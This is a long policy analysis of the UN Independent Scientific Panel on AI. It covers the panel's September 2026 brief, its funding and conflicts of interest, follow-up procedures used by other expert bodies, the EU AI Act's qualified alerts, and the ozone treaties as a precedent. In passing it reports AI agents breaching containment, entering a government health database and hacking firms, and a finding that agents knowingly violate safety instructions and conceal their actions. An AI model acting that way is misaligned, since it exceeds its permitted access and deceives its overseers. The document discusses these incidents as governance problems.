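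UN News covered the brief on the same day. The headline read like a recommendation partly because the press release quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson criticized the brief over who was to blame.

AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in that week's general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

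The dates make it hard to credit the brief with any of this. Guterres had named runaway AI as an existential threat days before the session opened. France, which convened the Security Council meeting, can hardly have arranged a ministerial briefing in two days. Governments also had recent incidents of their own to discuss. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day of the meeting, Australia's leader announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

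Kratsios, from the White House, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had said much the same in February, so the brief did not change the American position. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The deal covers a similar subject to the brief, but two rival governments are unlikely to have negotiated it in the days after the brief came out.

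The brief probably gave diplomats a UN document to cite while the subject was in the news. None of the official statements described here addressed its findings, but no government had to respond to them. It is too early to judge the brief by one week of speeches. Stronger evidence of its influence would be a government citing it when introducing a rule on reporting AI incidents, or the Dialogue co-chairs making such incidents a topic for May 2027.

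### The calendar for 2027

At the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The United Nations' *FAQ* wrongly describes the review as coinciding with the Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Those dates fall in the 81st session, which opened on 8 September 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *Digital Governance Calendar*, and lasts a year.

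The review cannot start before September 2027, and the resolution would allow any date from then until the session ends in September 2028. The Center on International Cooperation gives the date as September 2027, while Global Partners Digital lists it as still to be decided.

The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, although it named venues only for 2026 and 2027. Unless the Assembly changes this schedule at the review, a third Dialogue should follow in Geneva in 2028.

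| Date | Event | Decision still open |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office | Whether to promote the panel's findings as Guterres did |
| January to April | The Dialogue's new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, prepare the meeting | For the co-chairs, which topics to choose; for the panel, whether to publish a brief in time to influence them |
| 3–4 May | Second Global Dialogue, with the panel's first full annual report | For the panel, whether to report what has happened to its 2026 findings |
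| Before the review (no fixed date) | Consultations on common understandings | For governments, whether to include outside checks on AI developers among the priority areas |
| By September | The Assembly's president appoints diplomats to lead talks on the format of the review | Whether the panel's co-chairs will speak at it |
| September 2027 at the earliest | High-level review of the Compact | For the Assembly, whether to continue, change or leave alone the panel's mandate |

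The panel's co-chairs can also ask for one or two exchanges with the Assembly during the year. An exchange soon after the May meeting would be useful, because governments would have the full report by then and could still raise its findings in the consultations.

If the Assembly makes no decision at the review, the panel does not automatically close, because the resolution has no end date. But its members' three-year terms end in early 2029, and somebody would have to appoint their successors. The United States could not block a renewal alone if other governments voted as they did in February 2026. A more likely danger is that those governments keep the panel but narrow its subjects or stop paying for it.

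The governments that decide the panel's future in late 2027 are among those whose conduct it assesses in May, so the review also gives the panel an incentive to leave out the findings those governments would most dislike.

### How often to publish, how sharply and in whose name

More frequent reports keep a subject in front of governments but leave less time for checking. Thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN's biodiversity panel takes three years over an assessment, which allows extensive review of drafts. The AI panel published its September brief about two months after the incident, as an "advance unedited version" that it can replace with a corrected one. The press release for the brief prints one of Lu's sentences twice. That mistake is harmless, but if a wrong figure were published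 as quickly, critics could quote it for years.

Before the Assembly settled the mandate, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a much busier schedule. Each working group would publish a report and an update six months later, with further reports on timely topics. Five working groups would produce about ten documents a year, not counting the further reports. Few ministries could respond to so many, and the panel's members have other jobs. Bengio, for example, is a professor and co-president of the AI safety organisation LawZero.

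One or two briefs a year, each timed for an upcoming decision, would probably be more useful. The September brief coincided with a week of speeches, which helped it get attention. A brief in early 2027 would get less media attention, but it could reach the Dialogue's co-chairs while they are still choosing topics and reach governments before they start negotiating priorities.

Choosing between vivid and cautious wording is harder. In September the panel said "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and UN News quoted the phrase. Vivid wording reaches more people than hedged wording, as Ressa acknowledged in July. But nobody can test whether a model of safeguarding is unravelling, and officials who consider the risks speculative can dismiss the whole brief as alarmist.

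The panel can be specific about facts instead. The same press release states that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" but doesn't identify who overlooked them. Since the agents compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, a reader cannot tell which company the panel means. Naming the company and the missing practice would be less dramatic, but a regulator could act on the statement and the company could dispute it with evidence. It would also partly address the criticism from Salvaggio and from Aneja and Gupta, who want the panel to be clearer about who is responsible.

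Naming companies makes it harder for the panel's 40 experts to agree. In their July 2026 article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue that the panel should show its disagreements and state how confident it is in each finding. The first report gave only the broad consensus. If the panel followed their advice, it could publish a contested finding with the dissent beside it instead of weakening the wording until everyone accepted it. Opponents would quote the dissent, but they would find it harder to argue that the panel had concealed it.

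Members can also speak as individuals, as Ressa did at the July briefing. They serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution does not stop them from recommending a law or criticising a government under their own names. This is the quickest way to turn a finding into a request. But a reader who sees "co-chair of the UN panel" beside a demand for regulation will probably attribute the demand to the panel, even if it comes with a disclaimer.

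For that reason, the co-chairs have less freedom to campaign than the other 38 members. Tucker and colleagues already observe that the Preliminary Report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics. If the co-chairs campaigned on the same risks, more readers would suspect that the panel's priorities were the co-chairs' own. A member who specialises in labour markets or health could make a public request in that field with less risk to the panel.

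### Conflicts of interest, missing rules and money

A company or government that wants to ignore a report can attack its authors instead of its evidence. The panel has left itself vulnerable to this in some ways, and it could fix several of these weaknesses itself.

The four members who work mainly for large US technology firms are an obvious target for critics. The Assembly anticipated this problem and allowed no more than two members from the same organisation. It also required members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their terms. In its *FAQ*, the United Nations cites these disclosures as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, and they know things about AI development that outsiders do not.

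This reply is incomplete because the public cannot see the disclosures. The Assembly did not require the panel to publish them, and Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests when the first report came out. They compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The panel could adopt any of these practices, though confidential forms would do little to reassure people who already distrust it. Tucker and colleagues favour full publication and a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest.

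The donors raise similar questions. In its Preliminary Report, the panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector, but did not give amounts or conditions. The resolution calls for donors' contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that standard. Tucker and colleagues state that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Such ties are common in the field, and Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, discloses that it has also received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

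*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times four days after the September brief, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the outlet's investigation. These ties do not by themselves show that the panel's findings are false. Its defenders can note that the brief gave an unflattering account of an incident at OpenAI, and its critics can reply that the account blamed the agents more than the company. The brief alone cannot settle whether the ties influenced it. If the panel published the amounts and conditions of the donations and each member's interests, readers could at least check whether people connected to a company had drafted the passages about it.

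Another weakness is that the panel depends on companies for evidence. It warned that developers largely assess their own safety, yet Tucker and colleagues note that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about AI capabilities. The September brief was somewhat better because it used an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR as well as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

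The panel also began work without rules of procedure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. A plenary of member states sets the climate and biodiversity panels' rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, but the UN panel has no equivalent body. Its members can therefore write their own rules. Before the May 2027 report, they could publish a method for choosing topics, weighing evidence and handling dissent. If they wait until the review, governments may write the rules instead.

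Tucker and colleagues asked in July whether governments could filter the conclusions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments do not approve the panel's reports, and the panel stated in September that the UN does not review or approve its findings either. The role of the UN secretariat is less clear. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give the secretariat role to the UN's digital office, but that office now coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from two other UN agencies. The secretariat provides "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, and the panel could explain in each report what that support consisted of.

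Funding may be the hardest problem to solve. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited donors to pay for the rest. Camelli and de Mooij report that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, and the organisation's budget is under strain. A donor government that dislikes a finding can decline to pay for the next report, though it cannot change the finding itself.

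Tucker and colleagues propose that donors contribute to a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with one publication. That would weaken a donor's influence over any particular brief, although a large donor could still leave. Regular UN funding would be steadier, but governments negotiate that budget every year, including the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members. For now, a pool with several medium-sized donors and published amounts looks safer than relying on a few large donors or on annual budget negotiations.

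## Procedures that make governments reply to expert advice

A government can disregard the UN panel's findings without saying so, because resolution 79/325 does not require a reply. Many other expert bodies have a follow-up mechanism, a fixed procedure for checking or asking what the recipient of a report did about it. The mildest mechanisms only keep a public record. Stronger ones set a deadline, require reasons for inaction, or put a country on a list of countries that investors avoid. Nearly all of these mechanisms follow up on recommendations, so a panel that makes only findings would have to adapt the procedure.

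### Public tracking

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) is a small team of inspectors who examine how UN agencies manage their money, staff and programmes. Under the unit's statute, the head of an agency must send comments on a report to the agency's governing body within three months, or within six if the report covers several agencies. The head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, sent such comments in March 2026. ITU's *JIU reports on United Nations system-wide issues for 2025* (2026) lists the recommendations addressed to its governing bodies and any comments from the secretariat.

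An agency faces no penalty for declining a recommendation, or for accepting it and then doing nothing. But the Joint Inspection Unit keeps following up, and reports each year on how many recommendations agencies have accepted and how many of those they have implemented. Its report for 2025 covers recommendations going back to 2017. The share of all recommendations carried out is the acceptance rate multiplied by the implementation rate, so an agency that accepts 70% and implements 80% of those has carried out 56%.

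According to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, each agency's focal points report this information themselves, and the unit planned to publish it on its website in the first half of 2026, broken down by report and by organisation. Publication would let outsiders check an agency's claims against its budget and rules.

Tracking is the easiest procedure for the UN panel to copy because it does not need governments' consent. But the inspectors can ask agency staff about changes that leave no public trace, and an outside group that kept the record would miss those changes.

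### A reply by a deadline

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write safety rules. The regulators that can, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, belong to the Department of Transportation. By law, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable for any action and detailed reasons for any refusal.

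The board publishes the correspondence and classifies each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. It can keep a recommendation open for years while it presses for action. If the Secretary refuses or misses the deadline, the board cannot impose a fine or write the rule itself, but members of Congress and victims' families can see who refused and why.

The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. The 90-day rule cannot explain all of this, because the figure includes airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which do not have the Secretary's legal duty to reply. The recommendations are also unusually easy to answer, because they usually follow a particular accident and ask a named organisation to fix a particular fault. The September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also followed an incident, but its finding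 that safeguards "are not advancing at the pace of capabilities" has no obvious recipient.

Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, reports to Parliament each summer on the government's progress in cutting emissions. Ministers must present a response to Parliament by 15 October, although they can extend the deadline by order. They answered the 2022 report in March 2023. A court could in principle order a minister to issue an overdue response, but the Act does not require ministers to accept the committee's advice.

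The committee can test each response the following year. In 2024, 15 years after its first progress report, it judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. Governments had replied throughout that time, so the duty to reply had produced a long public record of their reasons but not enough policy. Britain's emissions might have been higher without the duty, but there is no comparison case to test this.

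### Act or explain

The European Union (EU) set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for threats to the financial system as a whole. The Board sends recommendations to governments, national regulators and EU bodies, each with a deadline by which the recipient must report what it has done or give an adequate justification for doing nothing. The Board judges these replies, because a minister can meet a deadline with a letter that has little substance.

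Assessors grade each addressee on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and decide whether any explanation for inaction is good enough. If it is not, the board informs the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, but it cannot fine anyone. It publishes results for each recommendation instead of a single compliance rate, which makes sense when one recommendation is for a new law and another is for better statistics.

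The national central banks that receive or help carry out many of these recommendations also sit on the board. They know the subject well enough to recognise a weak excuse, but they take turns judging one another.

The UN panel would find this procedure harder to adopt than a simple deadline. If a government replied that outside audits of AI developers were too expensive, an assessor would have to make the kind of policy judgement that the panel's mandate excludes. The panel could still judge replies that disputed its evidence.

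### Recommendations from other governments and grades from experts

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records. Each of the UN's 193 member states comes up for review about every five years. Other governments make recommendations, and the state under review must tell the UN Human Rights Council which ones it supports and which it "notes", a polite way of declining them. It must reply before the Council adopts the outcome, usually a few months after the review.

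States support roughly three-quarters of the recommendations they receive. *Beyond Promises*, a 2014 study by the Geneva organisation UPR Info, found that about halfway between two reviews, 48% of recommendations had led to at least partial action, including some that states had only noted. The study drew on information from governments, campaigners and others, so it is better evidence than a government's word alone, but it does not show that the review caused the action.

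The procedure depends on states attending. In November 2025 the United States did not attend its own scheduled review. The Council's rules allow it to address "persistent non-cooperation", but they do not specify a penalty. The United States also rejects the UN panel's authority, so it would probably ignore a duty to reply to the panel too.

Separate committees of independent experts monitor the human rights treaties. After reviewing a country, the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, selects a few urgent recommendations and asks the government to report on how it has acted on them, in recent practice within three years. The committee then grades each response from A, for largely satisfactory action, to C, for unsatisfactory action. A state that does not cooperate gets a D, and a state that acts against the recommendation gets an E. The committee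 publishes the grades and returns to the subject at the next review.

A D grade for failing to reply would be useful for an AI panel because it puts a government's silence on record. A poor grade is less likely to change policy by itself. In *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies* (2015), the legal scholar Jasper Krommendijk studied how the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland responded to the UN's human rights committees. He found that most recommendations had little effect, and that the more influential ones usually had support from domestic groups or politicians.

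### Lists that escalate

The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, mostly governments. Experts from other countries evaluate each country against the standards. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to fix them. If the country does not, the task force agrees an action plan with its government and places the country on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. The task force reviews the list three times a year.

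If a country still does not make enough progress, the task force can move it to the black list and ask governments to make their banks apply extra checks. In the most serious cases it also asks for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings with that country. By 2024 the task force had publicly identified more than 100 jurisdictions and had removed more than 80 of them from its lists after reforms.

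Investors and banks often react to a grey-listing before any government imposes a penalty. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, uses data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of gross domestic product when a country goes on the list. Because weakly governed countries are both more likely to be listed and less attractive to investors, Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select which other differences between countries to control for. This reduces the risk of blaming the list for other problems but cannot remove it.

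An AI panel could not easily gain this power. The task force has detailed standards, teams of evaluators and banks that react to its lists, while governments have not agreed on equivalent standards for AI. The task force has grey-listed Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, although evaluators found serious gaps in both.

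### The EU AI Act's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, created a scientific panel of AI experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. These models can perform many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The panel can formally demand the office's attention to a particular model by sending it a "qualified alert".

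According to the text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can then formally designate the model as having systemic risk, which obliges its developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

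The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the route an alert takes:

1. Members of the panel decide to prepare an alert. They can do this on their own initiative, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They set out the facts and their reasons, and name a contact at the company that provides the model.
3. A majority of the panel's members must approve the alert. With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes.
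4. The panel sends the alert through a secure system, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can ask for more information, in which case the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
6. The office closes the alert or decides to use its powers. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
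7. If the office goes ahead, the panel's secretariat appoints three experts to advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission can then demand documents and information from the company. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself, and may appoint experts from the panel to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page.

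Companies have a financial reason to cooperate. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* notes that they face fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also allows fines for failing to comply with a requested measure.

The Commission has more freedom. Under Article 90, it "may" use its powers after an alert, so 31 experts can force a decision within about two weeks but cannot force action. The regulation also does not expressly require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert. Oddly, it does require them when the office refuses to help the panel get information from a company, a request that needs the support of only a third of the members. The alert procedure is stronger than anything the UN panel has, but weaker than "act or explain" at securing an explanation.

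The procedure was slow to start. In July 2025 MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts during the year before its full enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there were no experts to send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

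The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit this small may need the panel's expertise, but it may also struggle to evaluate a model thoroughly after an alert.

The European Commission's list of experts shows Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Yoshua Bengio as one of its 60 members. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Members then contributed questions to the formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. At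 the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

The Commission's account of that meeting does not mention a qualified alert, and nobody had publicly announced one by early December 2026. A confidential alert is possible, because the regulation does not expressly list alerts among the documents to be published. It does list the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests.

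The Commission could question the two companies without an alert. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the companies after their agents hacked other firms, and adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One likely ground for dispute is that OpenAI's agents were under internal evaluation at the time, while much of the Act concerns models that companies have placed on the EU market. An alert from the panel would not settle the dispute, because it can only trigger powers the Commission already has.

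In an open letter, three civil-society organisations, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories also want the EU to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations. The Act can compel a company to answer, but unless the AI Office can check the answer, it may not know whether it is true.

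A practical way for the UN panel to get a finding to a regulator is through a member of the EU panel, who could put the UN panel's evidence into a draft alert. The evidence would have to concern a particular model and a concrete risk to the EU. A general finding that safeguards lag behind capabilities would not be enough, but a documented account of how a named model evaded its safeguards might be. Bengio could propose such an alert himself, but because he co-chairs the UN panel, it would be safer for another EU panel member to lead it.

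### How far to trust the figures

A committee may have a high acceptance rate because it asks for little. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton studied seven committees of the British House of Commons, to which the government is expected to reply within two months. The government accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar share. About a third of the calls for significant policy change succeeded, and calls for small changes succeeded more often.

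The Universal Periodic Review has the same problem. The political scientist Edward McMahon sorted its recommendations by how much they demanded, and found that states accept those asking for specific action less readily than those asking them to consider or continue something. A government would more easily support a recommendation to "continue efforts to improve AI safety" than one to "require an outside audit of risk thresholds by June."

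A body's reported success rate also depends on whether it counts undecided recommendations. Suppose recipients carry out 60 of its 100 recommendations, refuse 15 and leave 25 undecided. The success rate is 80% if the body counts only the settled cases and 60% if it counts them all. Difficult recommendations tend to stay undecided longest, so leaving them out usually overstates success.

Governments can also claim credit for steps they had already planned. A reply to the Climate Change Committee may list a subsidy that the finance ministry approved before the committee wrote its report. The reply would accurately report that the recommendation was implemented, even though the committee had not influenced the decision. Self-reported implementation rates are therefore better evidence of what governments did than of whether expert advice influenced them.

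No published study seems to compare similar advice with and without a duty to reply. The US Secretary of Transportation must reply to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations and manufacturers need not, but a difference in their acceptance rates would be weak evidence of the duty's effect. A regulator considering a rule for a whole industry faces a different decision from a company fixing its own aircraft.

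The comparative evidence for escalating lists is better. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that countries on the Financial Action Task Force's list adopted laws against terrorist financing that met its standards sooner than unlisted countries did. Her results support the idea that pressure from banks and investors changes laws, but they don't show that a letter due in 90 days would.

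### What a duty to reply to the UN panel would involve

Suppose the UN panel publishes ten findings when it presents its annual report on 3 May 2027, and all 193 member states have 90 days to answer each one. A government could agree, contest the evidence or report action. The replies would be due on 1 August, about a month before the General Assembly session that will review the panel's mandate.

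Full compliance would produce 193 × 10 = 1,930 replies. The following estimate assumes that recording, translating and publishing each reply takes two hours. It also assumes that 30% of replies report action, each of which takes staff eight hours to check, and that 10% contest the evidence, each of which takes panel members 20 hours to answer.

Processing would then take 3,860 hours and checking another 4,632. Together, these would take five years of staff time at 1,700 working hours a year. The contested replies would take the panel's 40 members 3,860 hours, or about 97 hours each. The table compares this design with two smaller ones. One includes only the 117 governments that voted to appoint the panel's members. The other covers 20 governments and three findings. Its estimate assumes that half of the replies report action and one third contest the evidence, because these governments would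 have more to report and to defend.

| Design | Replies | Staff time | Time per panel member |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 193 governments, ten findings | 1,930 | 5 years | 97 hours |
| 117 governments, ten findings | 1,170 | 3 years | 59 hours |
| 20 governments, three findings | 60 | 9 weeks | 10 hours |

The largest design is possible but expensive for a panel that depends partly on donors. Five staff would equal more than a fifth of the Joint Inspection Unit's secretariat, which had 23 members according to the unit's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The UN has little money for new posts. IISD reports that the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before. The UN human rights office, which supports both the Universal Periodic Review and the expert committees, is losing staff. *UN80 reform* (2026), by IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, reports that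 the Secretary-General proposed eliminating 105 of the office's posts and that a budget committee recommended further cuts.

Many of the 1,930 replies would also have little substance. The UN panel found in September that current training methods can lead AI agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. A government with its own testing institute could check this finding. Most others could only agree, which they could do easily. The panel would then have a high acceptance rate that meant very little.

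The smaller design would probably work better. The panel could choose three findings about specific practices, such as the lack of outside checks on risk thresholds. The 20 governments could be those that host the leading developers or the largest AI computing clusters, plus others that volunteer. A published rule for choosing governments would make it harder to accuse the panel of singling out its critics. The panel could also send the questions to the developers, who can answer some of them more directly than any government.

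A government that chooses "agree" from the three permitted answers should also have to say what it will do or why it will do nothing, as the European Systemic Risk Board requires. Otherwise, "agree" would let governments formally praise a finding without acting on it. The secretariat could publish every reply unedited and mark missing ones "no reply". To stay within its non-prescriptive mandate, the panel would answer only objections to its evidence and leave others to judge the policy reasons.

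Only the General Assembly could require member states to reply to the panel, but the panel's co-chairs could invite voluntary replies in May without waiting for the review. The White House would probably not answer, and some other governments would send a list of existing programmes. Even so, a legislator in one of those countries could ask a minister about the specific reply, or about the blank space beside the country's name.

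## How expert findings enter treaties

With a duty to reply, a government answers one report at a time. A treaty can go further and commit its members, known as parties, to keep consulting scientists for as long as it is in force. Treaties do this in four main ways:

- In a standing review, the parties must reconsider their rules at fixed intervals in the light of new evidence.
- In a request for a special report, the parties ask scientists a question that they want answered before they negotiate.
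- In a periodic stocktake, the parties compare their collective progress with the treaty's goals.
- With adjustable limits, the parties can tighten numbers in the treaty at a meeting, without each country having to ratify a new text.

The ozone agreements rely on standing reviews and adjustable limits, and the climate agreements on special reports and stocktakes.

### The ozone treaties, 1974 to 1987

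In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine breaks down ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

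Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States restricted CFCs before any global agreement, according to Jehn (2026). Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed regulation. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a compromise. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but did not limit any chemical.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. This ozone hole alarmed governments. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had agreed on what caused the hole. President Ronald Reagan endorsed the protocol and the US Senate approved it unanimously, according to Senate testimony by Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator.

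The first version of the Montreal Protocol set modest limits. Its original *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. In March 1988 an international group of scientists concluded that chlorine from human-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments had agreed to the first cuts about six months before this finding, but 13 years after the first warning.

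In the Montreal Protocol, governments first agreed to halve CFCs, on incomplete evidence, and gave themselves a way to do more later. People who cite the protocol as a model for AI sometimes reverse the order of evidence and agreement. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a global AI institution, describes scientists discovering the cause of the ozone hole and countries then agreeing to phase out CFCs.

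### How a new finding changes a binding limit

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Separate panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. The technology panel includes experts from industries that used the regulated chemicals, so it can tell the parties where those chemicals could be replaced and how soon. The scientific panel's latest report is due at the end of 2026, and *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, already includes an executive summary.

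The parties can then change the limits under Article 2(9). The current text, in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) as later amended, sets out the steps:

1. The protocol's secretariat sends a proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
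4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the official notice of it goes out.

A tighter limit can therefore take effect about a year after someone proposes it, and a government that voted against it must comply or leave the protocol. The parties are not known to have ever used the vote. Reluctant governments may have compromised because they could lose one, but the record cannot show that.

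At meetings in 1990 and 1992 the parties replaced the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Developed countries had to cut their consumption of the main CFCs by 75% from 1994 and end it from 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

This procedure only works for chemicals already on the protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 they used an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the scientific panel estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

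Governments have already promised to reconsider their limits on ozone-depleting substances whenever a new assessment arrives, so the ozone scientists do not need to tell them what to do. The UN's AI panel is also restricted from telling governments what to do, but governments have made no such promise in any AI treaty.

### Why the ozone treaties worked

The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, disputed the science for years, then supported international limits in 1986 and promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, although the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation also mattered. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement offered DuPont and a few other producers a market for more expensive substitutes.

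Accounts differ on whether the substitutes or the treaty came first. Jehn writes that the big producers backed a phase-out only after finding substitutes. MIT Technology Review gives more weight to the market the agreement created, and reports that DuPont, by its own account, spent $500 million on developing substitutes over the next few years. Both are probably right, because DuPont had promising chemicals by the mid-1980s but little reason to build factories for them while cheap CFCs remained legal.

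The role of public opinion is also disputed. Jehn attributes the first national restrictions mainly to pressure from citizens worried about their health and the environment. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, argues that public opinion was not necessarily an important factor. He cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems. The poll suggests that a government can join a strong treaty on a subject far from the top of voters' concerns, but it came about a decade after the early American rules on spray cans, so it does not contradict Jehn's account of them.

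The parties also gave countries economic reasons to join. They restricted trade in the regulated chemicals with countries outside the protocol. In 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying.

Because only one treaty of this kind has succeeded so fully, nobody can tell which of these conditions were essential.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

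The clearest similarity to CFCs is that only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most advanced AI models. A treaty could therefore cover most of these models without reaching thousands of firms. Some of those companies might also gain from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, much as DuPont gained from the ban on CFCs.

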